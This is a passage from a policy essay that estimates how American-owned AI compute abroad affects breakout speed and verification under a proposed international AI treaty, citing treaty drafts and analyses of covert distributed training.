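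The supply of chips to the Gulf could grow. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary agreement from May 2025 that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If those chips were GB300s, the American companies' share would be about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 4% of what they own now. They should add about 38 million H100-equivalents in the next year if growth continues at its present rate, so even if the UAE imported the full amount, the agreement would put less than 3% of their new compute there.

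A host country's ability to report a breakout may matter more than its ability to cut a site's power. Other states would want to know about a breakout early, and the host of a large site can monitor its electricity use and perhaps the usage records. But a government planning a secret run would keep it off foreign sites, which would make the run take about 15% longer and leave hosts with at most indirect signs. For example, foreign data centers might suddenly become much busier because American companies had sent their users there to free chips at home. This would be a weak signal, because companies also move work between sites for ordinary reasons.

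A host's influence could still matter before a breakout, while Washington is deciding whether to leave the treaty. American companies have invested billions of dollars in those sites and sell services from them, and they would lobby against a step that put their investments and sales at risk. The compute figures can't measure this pressure.

### What if inspectors watch only American soil?

The opposite worry is that foreign sites would help the United States cheat. If inspectors counted only chips in the United States, they would miss 13 units, slightly more than China's stock of 12.5. Combined, those chips could do 10^28 operations in about 35 days. Reaching the draft treaty's low ceiling wouldn't require combining them, since CoreWeave's building in Norway alone could do 10^24 operations in under six hours.

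This gap would be larger than the one that supporters of a treaty already accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or about a seventh of the American-owned chips abroad.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which an operator has to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. The whole American stock could do about 8 × 10^29 operations in a year, so to rule out a single run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip-hour in 800,000. That is hardly possible for one country, let alone for dozens. The paper also describes an easier method, which is to limit the links between groups of chips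 so that no group can join a larger run, whatever it is computing.

A treaty should cover American-controlled compute abroad as well as at home, and the published proposals mostly do. The draft by Scher and colleagues places the obligations on the country that hosts the chips, and most of the others call for a register of chip locations. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies, with access to their code, internal messages and records of compute use. These inspectors would see a run in Malaysia as easily as one in Texas, provided the company ran it through its own systems.

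Washington could still train where inspectors might miss it, either at a site in a country outside the treaty or by spreading a run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that training across many small clusters makes inspections for hidden sites harder, though whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers someone who collects thousands of chips in groups too small to report. MIRI's draft agreement bans this by treating chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but the ban is hard to enforce when each group looks legal on its own.

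American cloud regions abroad don't fit that description. A region with thousands of chips is far above the 16-chip limit, has local staff and draws megawatts from a local utility. The host government would almost certainly know about it, and would have to break the treaty itself to hide what the region was doing. The United States would gain the use of the 13% of its compute that is abroad, but would depend on a foreign government to keep the secret. That seems not worth the risk when the other 87% is at home. Foreign sites would be more attractive for a long covert project that Washington couldn't hide from inspectors in its own country.

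### How large the home stock is

The chips abroad hardly matter for the speed of an open breakout. The United States would have to lose 87.5 of its 100 units of compute before China had as much. If host countries gave the chips to China instead, the two would be level after 44 units had changed hands. That is more than three times the share abroad today and well above the 25% that seems to be the upper end for 2030, though the 50% limit in the repealed diffusion rule would have allowed that many abroad.

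A treaty could change this by reducing the stock at home. If the parties destroyed nine tenths of the chips in the United States but missed those abroad, American companies would have 8.7 units left at home and 13 abroad, and the speed of a breakout would depend on the foreign sites. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose destroying existing chips, partly to preserve the chips' benefits. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a breakout.

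The other way to make foreign sites matter is to deliberately put new chips there. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side puts new data centers where the other can destroy them without starting a war, or gives the other a remote kill switch for them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada.

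This would put far more compute at risk than commercial building abroad does. Suppose both sides follow the plan and the American stock starts at 100 units and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. After one year the United States has 250 units, of which 150 are new and within China's reach. If the deal fails and China destroys those 150, a run that would have taken 30 days on the full stock takes 75. After two years, 84% of the stock is within reach, and losing it would lengthen a 30-day run to more than six months. The plan would also largely remove the effect Gan describes of compute growth during a pause.

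Today's foreign sites do not work like this. American companies chose them for commercial reasons, and most are in countries friendly to the United States. China can't shut down a data center in Norway, and it would have to persuade the UAE to shut one down in Abu Dhabi. Iranian missiles can reach the sites in Abu Dhabi, but a US breakout from an AI treaty is unlikely to be Iran's reason for firing them.
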